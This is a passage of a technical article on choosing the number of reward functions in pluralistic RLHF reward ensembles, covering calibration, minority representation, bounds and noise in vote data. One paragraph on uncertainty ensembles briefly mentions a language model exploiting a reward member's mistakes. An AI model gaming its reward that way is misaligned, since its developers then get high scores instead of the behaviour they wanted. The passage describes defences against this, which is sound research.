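# How many reward functions a reward ensemble needs

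## What the members of a reward ensemble stand for

A reward ensemble is a set of learned scoring functions that developers use together when they train a language model on human preferences. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses only one. Annotators read a prompt and two candidate responses and vote for the response they prefer. Developers use many such votes to fit a reward function, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and then train the model to produce responses that score highly. This works well as long as annotators mostly agree. When they disagree for lasting reasons, say because some want short answers and others want thorough ones, a single reward function can give only one ranking of the responses, which often goes against the minority's preferences. An ensemble has several reward functions, called its members, so that each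 can represent a different ranking.

The right ensemble size *k*, the number of members, depends on what a member is supposed to stand for. Researchers use "ensemble" for at least three different things.

### From votes to a score

Most reward functions of this sort rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It converts the difference between two scores into the chance that an annotator prefers the first response:

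$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward function and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a gap of 0.41 gives 0.6, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9.

Fitting infers the scores from the votes. Each recorded vote for $y^+$ over $y^-$ adds a loss of $\log(1+\exp(-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))))$, and training adjusts the parameters of $r$ to make the total small. A vote adds almost nothing if the scores already predict it with confidence, and roughly the gap between the two scores if they strongly favor the other response.

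Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this assumes annotators are interchangeable and conflicting votes are noise around a shared truth. If the vote fraction (the share of annotators who prefer the first of two responses) is 0.6, every annotator may lean slightly towards the first response and waver, or 60% may be sure the first is better and 40% just as sure of the opposite. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases.

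### What one score does with disagreement

No reward function can place $y_1$ above $y_2$ and also $y_2$ above $y_1$, so if two groups order a pair in opposite ways, a single score gets at least one of them wrong. It is less obvious which ordering wins. The survey by Halpern and colleagues sets out the known answer for an idealized case, with unlimited votes and complete freedom to give each response any score. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to every score is zero, which forces

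$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) has the same theorem for annotators who differ in ways that the data do not record.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them 2, 3, 1. Response 1 beats each rival with probability 0.6. Response 2 beats response 1 with probability 0.4 and response 3 every time, an average of 0.7. A single score fitted to these comparisons therefore ranks response 2 highest, although 60% of annotators would have picked response 1. The score favours broadly acceptable responses, which may not be the majority's first choice. Majorities can also prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, even when each annotator's ranking is consistent. No single score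 can match all three of these preferences, but three equally weighted ensemble members, each with its own consistent ranking, can reproduce them exactly.

Training on the score then magnifies any gap between two responses' scores. In the idealized solution, the trained model's odds between two responses equal its original odds multiplied by $\exp(\beta \times \text{gap})$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors higher scores. With $\beta = 10$, the gap of 0.41 that came from a 60/40 split multiplies the odds by about 58.

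In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how well one reward function predicts a minority's preferences. They trained it on votes that GPT-4 supplied for two groups of simulated users, and varied the ratio between the groups. At 1:1, the function predicted the two groups' preferences with 67% and 70% accuracy. At 10:1, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built 60 artificial users so that 37% of the distinct response pairs drew opposite votes from different users. One shared scoring direction predicted 52% of held-out votes correctly, while each user's own direction predicted 91%.

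In both experiments the researchers planted the disagreement themselves, and the evidence from real votes is less clear. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two large public datasets that record who cast each vote, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from fitting anything specific to each user. To check that their method could detect individual preferences, they injected an artificial preference signal into the PRISM data, and held-out accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. The original data may still contain preferences that are weaker or encoded differently. The mathematical case against a single score is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement in a given dataset is stable enough for extra reward functions to capture.

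### Weights and pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define a *k*-ensemble as *k* reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$. No weight is negative and the weights sum to one. For any pair of responses, the ensemble has its own version of a vote fraction, namely the total weight of the members that score the first response higher:

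$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Write $p^*$ for the true share of people who prefer the first response. The pairwise calibration error is the mean squared gap between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) - p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

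The average runs over prompts and pairs of responses that the model produces before fine-tuning. An ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the error is at most $\varepsilon$. The formula uses only the order in which a member ranks two responses, not the margin. Halpern and colleagues chose this version partly because it is easier to analyse. It best matches the behaviour of the trained models when training follows the reward so closely that each model nearly always prefers the response its own reward function scores higher.

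### An example population

An invented population makes these definitions easier to check by hand. It has 1,000 annotators in three preference groups, where a preference group is a set of people whose choices one reward function describes well. Group A has 600 people, group B has 300 and group C has 100. Nobody ever votes against their own group's ordering, which is tidier than any real dataset. The pairs come in four equally common types:

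| Pair type | A (60%) prefers | B (30%) prefers | C (10%) prefers | Vote fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | second | second | 0.6 |
| 2 | first | second | first | 0.7 |
| 3 | first | first | second | 0.9 |
| 4 | first | first | first | 1.0 |

Three members that follow the orderings of A, B and C, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have a calibration error of exactly zero. With equal weights, the same members have an error of 0.032, mostly because the value for type 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

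The population casts 20,000 votes, which a developer might hold in named or anonymous form. In the named form, each annotator has an identifier and 20 comparisons. In the anonymous form, there are 5,000 pairs with 4 votes each and no record of who voted. Four votes per pair is realistic, since the human-labelled datasets that Halpern and colleagues used average between 3.5 and 7.6 votes per comparison. But it is so few that all four votes on a type 1 pair go to the first response about 13% of the time, which makes the pair look just like type 4. Twenty comparisons per person is also on the low side. The median user had 225 in the part of Community Alignment that Eldagla and colleagues kept after dropping everyone with fewer than 50 usable pairs.

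Because votes are anonymous, the members of a calibrated ensemble also need not match real groups, and more votes per pair would not fix this. For example, an ensemble could have four members instead of three. One member, with weight 0.6, prefers the first response on every type. The others prefer the second response on type 1 only (weight 0.1), on types 1 and 2 (weight 0.2), and on types 1, 2 and 3 (weight 0.1). The vote fractions are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the calibration error is again zero, but two of these members match nobody in the population and none has group C's ordering. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote fractions, so they aim for any calibrated ensemble and do not try to recover the hidden groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a fitted component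 can predict comparisons well without corresponding to any real community.

### Three things called an ensemble

In a *group ensemble*, each member stands for a set of people or, if the votes are anonymous, for a coherent point of view that accounts for some share of the votes. Chakraborty and colleagues sort named annotators into clusters and fit one reward function to each cluster. Halpern and colleagues use only vote fractions and add members one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. In both cases, the number of members needed depends on how many distinct orderings are worth keeping separate.

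*Shared reward functions* work differently. Here no person needs to match any single function, because each user's reward is a blend of all of them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

All users share the functions $\phi_j$, while the weights $w_{u,j}$ are specific to user $u$. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), each shared function scores a style such as conciseness or formality. The advantage is that a new user's few votes only have to determine the weights, as *LoRe* (2025) describes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds each annotator's reward function from a weighted blend of shared functions and treats the annotators as potential members of a jury.

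The size of a shared set is the number of directions in which people's tastes vary, which can be far smaller than the number of kinds of people. Two shared functions mixed in a thousand different proportions give a thousand different rewards. The number needed also depends on whether weights can be negative. Eldagla and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on artificial users with one shared function when they allowed negative weights, because one user can then reward what another penalizes. With *LoRe*'s non-negative weights, one function stayed at chance (51%) and it took two to reach 89%. Methods for choosing the number also differ. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, uses the point where a curve of eigenvalues bends.

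*Uncertainty ensembles* are the oldest of these in RLHF practice. Their members are several attempts to learn the same reward, so disagreement between them is a sign of error, not of pluralism. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines the members' scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for their variance, so that the language model gains less from exploiting one member's mistake. Each extra member takes more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes, and the question of size is how many members are needed for a usable estimate of error.

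### Four uses of a group ensemble

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic: it can present the whole range of reasonable answers, follow a chosen perspective, or match the distribution of answers in a population. Halpern and colleagues train a separate language model on each member of an ensemble, then turn each of these three ways into a method of running the ensemble. Wu and Bodhwani stress that success at one is not evidence of success at another. The three ways also depend on the weights to very different degrees.

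**Showing an answer from each member.** Every model answers the prompt, and the user sees the answers side by side or merged into one text. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that merges the output of community-specific models with an additional summarizing model. The weights are lost unless someone prints them next to the answers. In the example population, C's answer takes up as much space as A's, despite having a sixth of the support. Sorensen and colleagues see a risk of false balance here and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

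When an ensemble lets a user pick a member, the system answers with the one that best fits the user's declared preference. The system can also choose the member from a handful of votes. In a very simple test domain with two hidden groups, *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) selected a reward function for each group using a number of preferences equal to 2% of the training set, and recovered the right function for both. This use requires a member close to each user, and how common the user's taste is hardly matters. The zero-error ensemble without a member for C would therefore fail C's 100 people. Sorensen and colleagues add that someone still has to decide which perspectives to offer.

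**Sampling by weight.** For each request, the system draws a member with probability equal to its weight and returns that model's answer. Over many requests, 60% of answers follow A's ordering, 30% B's and 10% C's. Pairwise calibration is the natural measure for this use, and bad weights do the most damage here. Wu and Bodhwani warn against equal weights because splitting one perspective into two then increases its influence, although no human opinion has changed. In the example, three equally weighted members give A a third of the answers, and duplicating A's member raises that to half. The calibration error falls from 0.032 to 0.009 because A had too little weight before. Duplicating C's member instead would have raised the error. Even when the proportions are accurate, a harmful opinion that many people hold appears often, as Sorensen and colleagues observe.

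**The max-min objective.** The other three uses keep *k* separate models. Chakraborty and colleagues train a single model for everybody and have it raise the score of whichever member is currently worst served:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{j}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_j(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and the last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence with strength $\lambda$, penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, the algorithm computes the average reward of the current model's responses under each member, finds the lowest, and makes one training update to raise it. The method does not use the weights $\alpha_j$, so a group of 100 people counts as much as a group of 600.

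On one simulated dataset, the max-min model beat the base model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and in 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward, with one group outnumbering the other 10 to 1, scored 55% and 45%. GPT-4 judged the answers to only 50 prompts, and with so few, chance alone moves a win rate by about 7 points.

The objective also requires a developer to put the members' scores on a common scale before comparing who is worst served, and pairwise votes alone do not determine that scale. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score from one member does not change how well that member fits the votes. But it can change which member has the lowest average score, and therefore whose preferences the next update serves.

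## The lower limit on size, and what is lost below it

An ensemble with one member is ordinary RLHF, so the first problem with having too few members is how a single reward function treats people in the minority. The best-known theoretical answer comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who in 2024 proved what they call an impossibility result and used it to argue for their max-min objective.

### One reward function and an outnumbered group

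A reward function fitted to all annotators' votes approximates the pooled preferences, in which each group counts in proportion to its votes. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the first response with probability 0.9, and the other 10% prefer it with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.83, which is 0.07 away from the majority's probability and 0.63 away from the minority's.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend this from one pair to the whole reward function. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the single function, $\phi_u$ the parameters that would describe group $u$, and $w$ the group's share of the population. Then

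$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\,(1-w)}{4D}.$$

$D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features that the reward function uses. The distinctness $\delta$ is how much further group $u$'s preferences are from some reference group's than any other group's are. With only two groups, $\delta$ is the distance between them, which was 0.7 in the example above.

A second step carries the mismatch over to the language model. The alignment gap is what group $u$ loses, by its own reward, when it gets the model trained on the single function and not a model trained for the group alone:

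$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{64\,\lambda^2 L D^2}\;\delta\,(1-w)$$

$\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A strong penalty shrinks the bound, because a model that barely changes can't favor anyone much. The constant $\mu$ measures how well the features distinguish responses, and $L$ grows if the trained model makes some responses extremely rare.

The proof assumes that rewards are linear in fixed, bounded features, that votes are unlimited, that exactly one group is the most distant from the others, and that every response keeps some minimum probability. It also assumes that one reward function can reproduce the pooled preferences exactly, although a blend of several Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. The last step squares the mismatch but mistakenly leaves $\delta(1-w)$ unsquared. The argument supports only $\delta^2(1-w)^2$,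 which is a weaker bound because both factors are at most 1, but is still positive.

The result is less useful for choosing *k* than its name suggests. The factor $1-w$ is 0.9 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and 0.99 for one that makes up a hundredth, so the bound has no threshold at which a second reward function becomes necessary. Nobody knows $\mu$, $L$ or $\delta$ for a real dataset, either. The result is an argument that using one reward function leaves a distinctive group somewhat worse off.

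The experiments give a better idea of how much. In the test with GPT-4's simulated users, one group wanted answers an elementary school student could follow, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The intermediate ratios that Chakraborty and colleagues tried show where the single reward function's accuracy for the minority collapses:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average weighted by group size |
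|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the smaller group's loss in accuracy has already occurred at 2:1. At that ratio the group makes up a third of the users and gets predictions no better than a coin toss. Shrinking it to an eleventh lowers its accuracy by only another 7 points. The last column, calculated from the other two, is more worrying for anyone who monitors a single accuracy figure, because accuracy weighted by group size is as good at 10:1 as at 1:1. The plain average of the two groups, which Chakraborty and colleagues report as the total, falls from 68.6% to 56.8%.

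The language models trained on these functions show a similar pattern. On all three simulated datasets, the minority's win rate against the untrained base model fell from 52% to 54% at 1:1 to 45% to 46% at 10:1. At the ratios in between, the win rate varies irregularly (on one dataset it was lower at 2:1 than at 6:1), as one would expect with 50 prompts.

A smaller experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and one fifth wanted short ones. A review can be both, but the model trained on a single reward function wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. It missed the minority's preference because the majority's votes carried almost no information about length.

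Later work has mostly repeated the finding under similar conditions. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) again varied the minority's share on the film reviews, to compare max-min training with a successor. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces the minority's disadvantage to the averaging step, but it uses controlled preference data with fixed clusters and does not examine the effect in a deployed system.

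### A lower bound on the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a different kind of bound, on how well any single Bradley–Terry model can predict votes. They assume that each vote comes from one of *K* hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model. For every reward function $r$, the average prediction loss then satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_k\big(\bar p_k(x)\big)\Big] \;+\; H.$$

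The terms are as follows.

- $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the same logarithmic loss that developers minimize when they fit a reward function, averaged over the whole population.
- $\bar p_k(x)$ is the average probability, over pairs of responses to prompt $x$, that group $k$ prefers the first response.
- $\mathrm{Var}_k$ is the variance of these *K* averages, with every group counting equally. It is zero if the groups agree.
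- $\rho$ is the smallest share that any group has on any prompt. The product $\rho K$ reaches 1 only when all groups are the same size. A tiny group pulls it towards zero.
- $H$ is the loss that would remain if the predictor knew each voter's group, because people within a group also waver.
- The factor 2 comes from Pinsker's inequality, which converts a difference between probabilities into a minimum difference in logarithmic loss.

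The proof splits the loss into $H$ and a penalty for the distance between each group's probability and the model's single prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, that penalty is at least twice the squared distance. The model makes the same prediction for all *K* groups, and the mean squared distance from any one number to a set of numbers can't be smaller than the variance of that set.

Shen and colleagues average over a prompt's pairs before taking the variance. If the two responses are independent draws in random order, each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, so each group's average is exactly one half and the variance term disappears. Taking the variance for each pair before averaging avoids this problem, and the rest of the proof still holds.

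In the example population, group members never waver, so $H$ is zero. On pair types 1, 2 and 3, one of the three groups disagrees with the other two, which gives a variance of 2/9. On type 4 the variance is zero. The average is 1/6, so with $\rho = 0.1$ and $K = 3$ the corrected bound is 0.10. The best loss a single function can reach is 0.40. Much of the slack comes from using $\rho$, which weights all three groups as if they were as small as C. Weighting the variance by the groups' real shares raises the bound to 0.27.

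The proof uses only the fact that $r$ makes the same prediction whoever is voting. A mixture of three reward functions that has no information about the voter also makes one prediction per pair, so its minimum is also 0.40. The proof therefore doesn't show that several reward functions predict votes better than one. The extra functions help only when something indicates which of them applies, such as an annotator's earlier votes or the context that Shen and colleagues use to weight their functions.

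A single Bradley–Terry function can match every vote fraction in the example almost perfectly, with score gaps of 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2 on the first three types and a very large gap on the fourth. A language model trained hard on its scores would still give A's preferred response almost every time, so good probability forecasts from one reward function are not evidence that one is enough.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by using a single reward function. They trained one ordinary function and a set of ten on pairs labelled by nine criteria. The single function agreed with the label 88% of the time on humor and 87% on linguistic creativity, but only 47% on clarity, 42% on factual accuracy and 33% on scientific rigor. For each of those last three criteria, at least one of the ten functions exceeded 95%. The comparison somewhat overstates the set's advantage, since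 it picks the best function for each criterion after the fact. The training data also left out pairs on which all criteria agreed, which makes conflict more common than usual. On a second dataset, whose five criteria overlap more, the single function averaged 76% and the full method 78%. The loss from using only one function therefore depends heavily on how often the preferences in the data conflict.

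### One, two and three members in the example population

An ensemble with one member can only give each pair a vote fraction of 0 or 1. Its error is lowest when it sides with the majority on every pair, which leaves a squared error of $\min\{p^2, (1-p)^2\}$ on a pair whose actual vote fraction is $p$. Halpern and colleagues use the total of these errors as the lower bound for any single reward function. On the four datasets they tested, two to four members were enough to get below that bound on held-out prompts.

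In the example population, a majority prefers the first response on every type, so the best single member follows group A. Its squared errors are 0.16, 0.09, 0.01 and 0, which average 0.065.

With two members, the best partner for A is a function that follows B. It prefers the second response on types 1 and 2, where the shares of people who agree are 40% and 30%. One weight has to serve for both, and the best compromise is 0.35. The calibration error falls to 0.00375. A partner that followed C would leave an error of 0.034, nine times as much. A third member brings the error to zero:

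| Pair type | Population | One member | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.065 | 0.00375 | 0 |

Adding a second member to the ensemble removes 94% of the error. A developer who plots error against ensemble size would see a steep drop and then a nearly flat line, and would probably stop at two.

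Stopping at these two members leaves group C unrepresented. On type 3, where C alone prefers the second response, both members prefer the first. C's 100 people have no influence on any pair where they are the only ones to dissent. Letting them choose a member doesn't help either. A's ordering matches C's on types 2 and 4, and B's matches it on types 1 and 4, so either choice is right on half of the pair types, no better than chance.

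### Why a small group barely changes the average

The same thing happens in any population, and the reason takes two lines of algebra. Start with an ensemble that matches the vote fractions perfectly, and drop the members for a group with share $w$. On a given pair, let $v$ be the share of that group that prefers the first response, and let $q$ be the share among everyone else. The true vote fraction is

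$$p = (1-w)\,q + w\,v.$$

Once the remaining weights are scaled back up to one, the smaller ensemble gives $q$. Its error on the pair is

$$q - p = w\,(q - v).$$

Both $q$ and $v$ lie between 0 and 1, so the error is at most $w$ and the squared error is at most $w^2$. If a tenth of the population is left out, the squared error on any pair is at most 0.01. The limit falls to 0.0025 for a twentieth and 0.0001 for a hundredth.

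Dropping C from the three-member ensemble changes A and B's weights to 2/3 and 1/3, and moves the vote fractions on types 1 to 3 by 0.067, 0.033 and 0.1. Only the change on type 3 reaches the limit of 0.1, because A and B both oppose C there. The average error is 0.0039, and adjusting the weights reduces it to the 0.00375 given above.

Averaging over pairs dilutes the loss further. Suppose a tenth of the population disagrees with everyone else on 5% of pairs, and everyone agrees on the rest. An ensemble that ignores this group has a calibration error of $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. The error is just as small if those pairs concern something the group cares about a great deal.

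Halpern and colleagues prove the $w$ limit for a different purpose, which is to show that a developer can remove extreme members with little loss of calibration. If an ensemble starts with calibration error $\varepsilon$, removing members with total weight $w$ leaves an error of at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + w)^2$. They identify extreme members by a disagreement score, which is the probability that a member and a randomly chosen annotator disagree about a random pair. A member is an outlier if its score exceeds a chosen multiple of the lowest achievable score plus a margin that is zero when calibration is perfect.

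In the example, the orderings of A, B and C have disagreement scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. With a multiple of two, the smallest the theorem allows, C's member is an outlier, although nothing about C's preferences is alarming. The score depends only on how often a member disagrees with people at large, which is high for anyone with uncommon tastes. A developer who wants to exclude harmful views therefore has to look at what the member prefers.

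An ensemble with zero calibration error, like the four-member one with no member for C, can leave out far more than a tenth of the population. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, and so gets a model that is wrong on all three. Suppose 70% of people share the more common taste on each of these, independently of the other two, and every pair tests only one of them. Two members are then enough for perfect calibration. One has all three common tastes and a weight of 0.7, and the other has all three uncommon ones and a weight of 0.3. But only 34% of people match the first member and 3% the second. The other 63% have a mixture of tastes that neither member represents.

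### How many members always suffice

All of this concerns what goes wrong with too few members. Halpern and colleagues also prove a reassuring result in the other direction: for any tolerated error $\varepsilon$, there is an ensemble with

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{4\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

members, rounded up to a whole number, that does at least that well. An error of 0.05 needs at most 5 members and an error of 0.01 at most 25. The formula doesn't include the number of annotators, groups or possible responses, so it gives the same answer for a thousand people and for a billion.

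The proof imagines an unusual way to build an ensemble. Pick *k* annotators at random, allowing repeats. Give each one a reward function that reproduces their preferences perfectly, and a weight of $1/k$. On a pair with vote fraction $p$, each chosen annotator prefers the first response with probability $p$. The ensemble's vote fraction is then the result of a small opinion poll. On average it equals $p$, and its expected squared error is the variance of a poll of *k* people:

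$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4k}$$

The inequality holds because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. This limit holds for every pair, so it also holds for the expected calibration error of the random ensemble. Since the average error over all possible draws is at most $1/(4k)$, at least one draw has an error of at most $1/(4k)$. Choosing *k* so that $1/(4k) \le \varepsilon$ completes the proof.

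The number is a guarantee for the worst case, so it is often far larger than necessary. In the example population, the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.135, and a random ensemble of $k$ members has an expected error of $0.135/k$. A random ensemble therefore needs 36 annotators to match, on average, the error of 0.00375 that two well-chosen members achieve. Some of the difference comes from being able to choose the weights freely. One member with weight 0.6 can represent group A, while an equally weighted ensemble needs three members out of five.

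The theorem also shows only that a good ensemble exists. To follow the recipe, a developer would need each chosen annotator's complete preferences, including on pairs the annotator never saw. A developer who had them could draw a few random ensembles and keep the best, since at least half of all draws come within twice the $1/(4k)$ limit. The example population's 20 comparisons per named annotator fall far short of a complete ordering, and if votes are anonymous, the developer cannot pick out individual annotators.

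A small average error does not ensure that a given group has a member in the ensemble. If 25 random annotators form the ensemble, the chance that none of them belongs to a given 10% group is $0.9^{25}$, or about 0.07. For a 5% group it is $0.95^{25}$, or about 0.28. With the 5 members that suffice for an error of 0.05, the chance that a 10% group is missing rises to 0.59. This follows from the $w^2$ limit, because ignoring a tenth of the population on every pair adds an error of at most 0.01, which a tolerance of 0.01 allows.

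### Matching the votes exactly

The formula is useless at a tolerance of zero, because $1/(4\varepsilon)$ becomes infinite. For a single prompt with $m$ possible responses, Halpern and colleagues use geometry to get a finite answer. Any ranking of the responses can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of responses. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per pair, and the population's vote fractions are a weighted average of such points.

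Carathéodory's theorem, from the early twentieth century, limits how many points such an average needs. In a space with $d$ dimensions, $d + 1$ of them are always enough. An ensemble with

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} + 1$$

members can therefore match the vote fractions exactly. That is 4 members for three responses, 7 for four and 46 for ten. The same reasoning works across prompts if $d$ counts all the pairs, but then it soon stops being informative. For the 5,000 pairs in the example's anonymous dataset it gives 5,001 members, five times the number of annotators. Three are enough in that case because the population has only three orderings.

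Finding the exact ensemble is a separate difficulty. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do it for every set of vote fractions in time polynomial in the number of responses, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even with a single prompt and perfectly accurate vote fractions.

Exact ensembles are hard to find because some sets of vote fractions are impossible. Suppose 90% of people prefer response 1 to 2, 90% prefer 2 to 3, and 90% prefer 3 to 1. A consistent ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, so the fractions can't add up to more than 2, but here they add up to 2.7. With many responses, such contradictions become much harder to detect. A fast method for finding exact ensembles would also be a fast test of whether a set of fractions is possible, because it would fail on the impossible ones. By a known result in optimization,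 such a test would make it easy to minimize any weighted sum of vote fractions over the possible sets. This would solve minimum feedback arc set, the problem of ordering items joined by arrows so that the fewest arrows point backwards. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast solution to it would give fast solutions to many other problems for which none have been found in decades of research.

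This is less of a problem in practice. With four responses there are only 24 rankings, and a computer can find suitable weights for them immediately. The theorem also covers only exact matching in the worst case, not how hard it is to get close on ordinary data. Still, it means a developer with a large problem has to rely on approximate methods, such as the step-by-step procedure that Halpern and colleagues use. If such a method fails to reach a low error at some *k*, a better ensemble of that size may still exist.

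### Setting a minimum group size

To set the lower limit, a developer needs both an error tolerance and a decision about the smallest group that must have its own ensemble member. The developer should make that decision before looking at any error curve. In the example population, a tolerance of 0.005 alone permits two members, but requiring one for every group of at least 10% raises the minimum to three.

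The table shows what different choices imply. Groups don't overlap, so at most $1/w$ of them can have a share of $w$ or more. The last column gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of including one particular group, and applies only to ensembles built from randomly chosen annotators.

| Smallest group to include | Most that omitting it can add to the error on a pair | Most groups of at least this size | Random draws for a 95% chance of including it |
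|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 299 |

The error tolerance is still needed alongside a minimum group size, because many small groups can add up to a large share of the population. In a population with three groups of 20% each and forty groups of 1% each, a 10% minimum requires only three members, which leave out 40% of the people. If the forty small groups all oppose the three large ones on some pair, the squared error on that pair is 0.16. If this happens on enough pairs, the average error exceeds the tolerance, and the ensemble needs at least one more member to represent what the small groups have in common.

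## What the preference data can reveal about the number of groups

A developer who wants an ensemble member for every group of at least 10% has to find out how many such groups there are, usually from votes alone. Whether this is possible depends on the number of votes, whether the dataset records who cast them, and which responses people chose between.

### The noise floor

The calibration error compares an ensemble's vote fractions with the true ones, which nobody observes. A developer sees only the fraction among *n* votes on each pair. With four votes, that fraction can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so an ensemble that correctly gives a type 1 pair a value of 0.6 never matches it exactly.

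Write the observed fraction as $\tilde p = p + e$, where $p$ is the true fraction and $e$ is the sampling error. The ensemble's measured error on one pair is then

$$(\hat p - \tilde p)^2 = (\hat p - p)^2 - 2(\hat p - p)\,e + e^2.$$

If the pair is held out, meaning that the developer did not use its votes to fit the ensemble, $e$ has nothing to do with $\hat p$ and averages zero. The middle term disappears on average. The last term averages $p(1-p)/n$, the variance of a poll of *n* people, which gives

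$$\text{expected measured error} \;=\; \text{calibration error} \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right].$$

Halpern and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The second term is the noise floor, the error that even a perfect ensemble has when each pair has only a few votes. In the example population, $p(1-p)$ averages 0.135.

| Votes per pair | Noise floor | Compared with the error from omitting group C (0.00375) |
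|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 36 times |
| 4 | 0.034 | 9 times |
| 10 | 0.0135 | 3.6 times |
| 36 | 0.00375 | equal |

With four votes per pair, the perfect three-member ensemble has an expected measured error of 0.034, and the best two-member ensemble has 0.0375. Neither number alone shows whether a group is missing.

A developer with at least two votes per pair can estimate the floor as the average of $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)/(n-1)$ and subtract it. The divisor is $n-1$ rather than $n$ because small panels disagree less, on average, than the population they come from.

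The same effect inflates simple agreement figures. Three annotators who choose by coin toss split either 3–0 or 2–1, so the larger side gets 75% of the votes on average. With four annotators, it gets 69%. Halpern and colleagues report an average majority share of 74% in the human-rated dataset HelpSteer2, which has 3.5 votes per pair, so that figure alone is not evidence that its annotators agree. For MultiPref, with 4 votes per pair, the share is 63%, which is lower than independent coin tosses would produce, so something else, such as ties or the selection of pairs, must have lowered it. Only the Reddit summaries, with 84% on 7.6 votes per pair, are clearly above the coin-toss level, which is about 64% for eight votes.

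### Comparing two sizes on the same pairs

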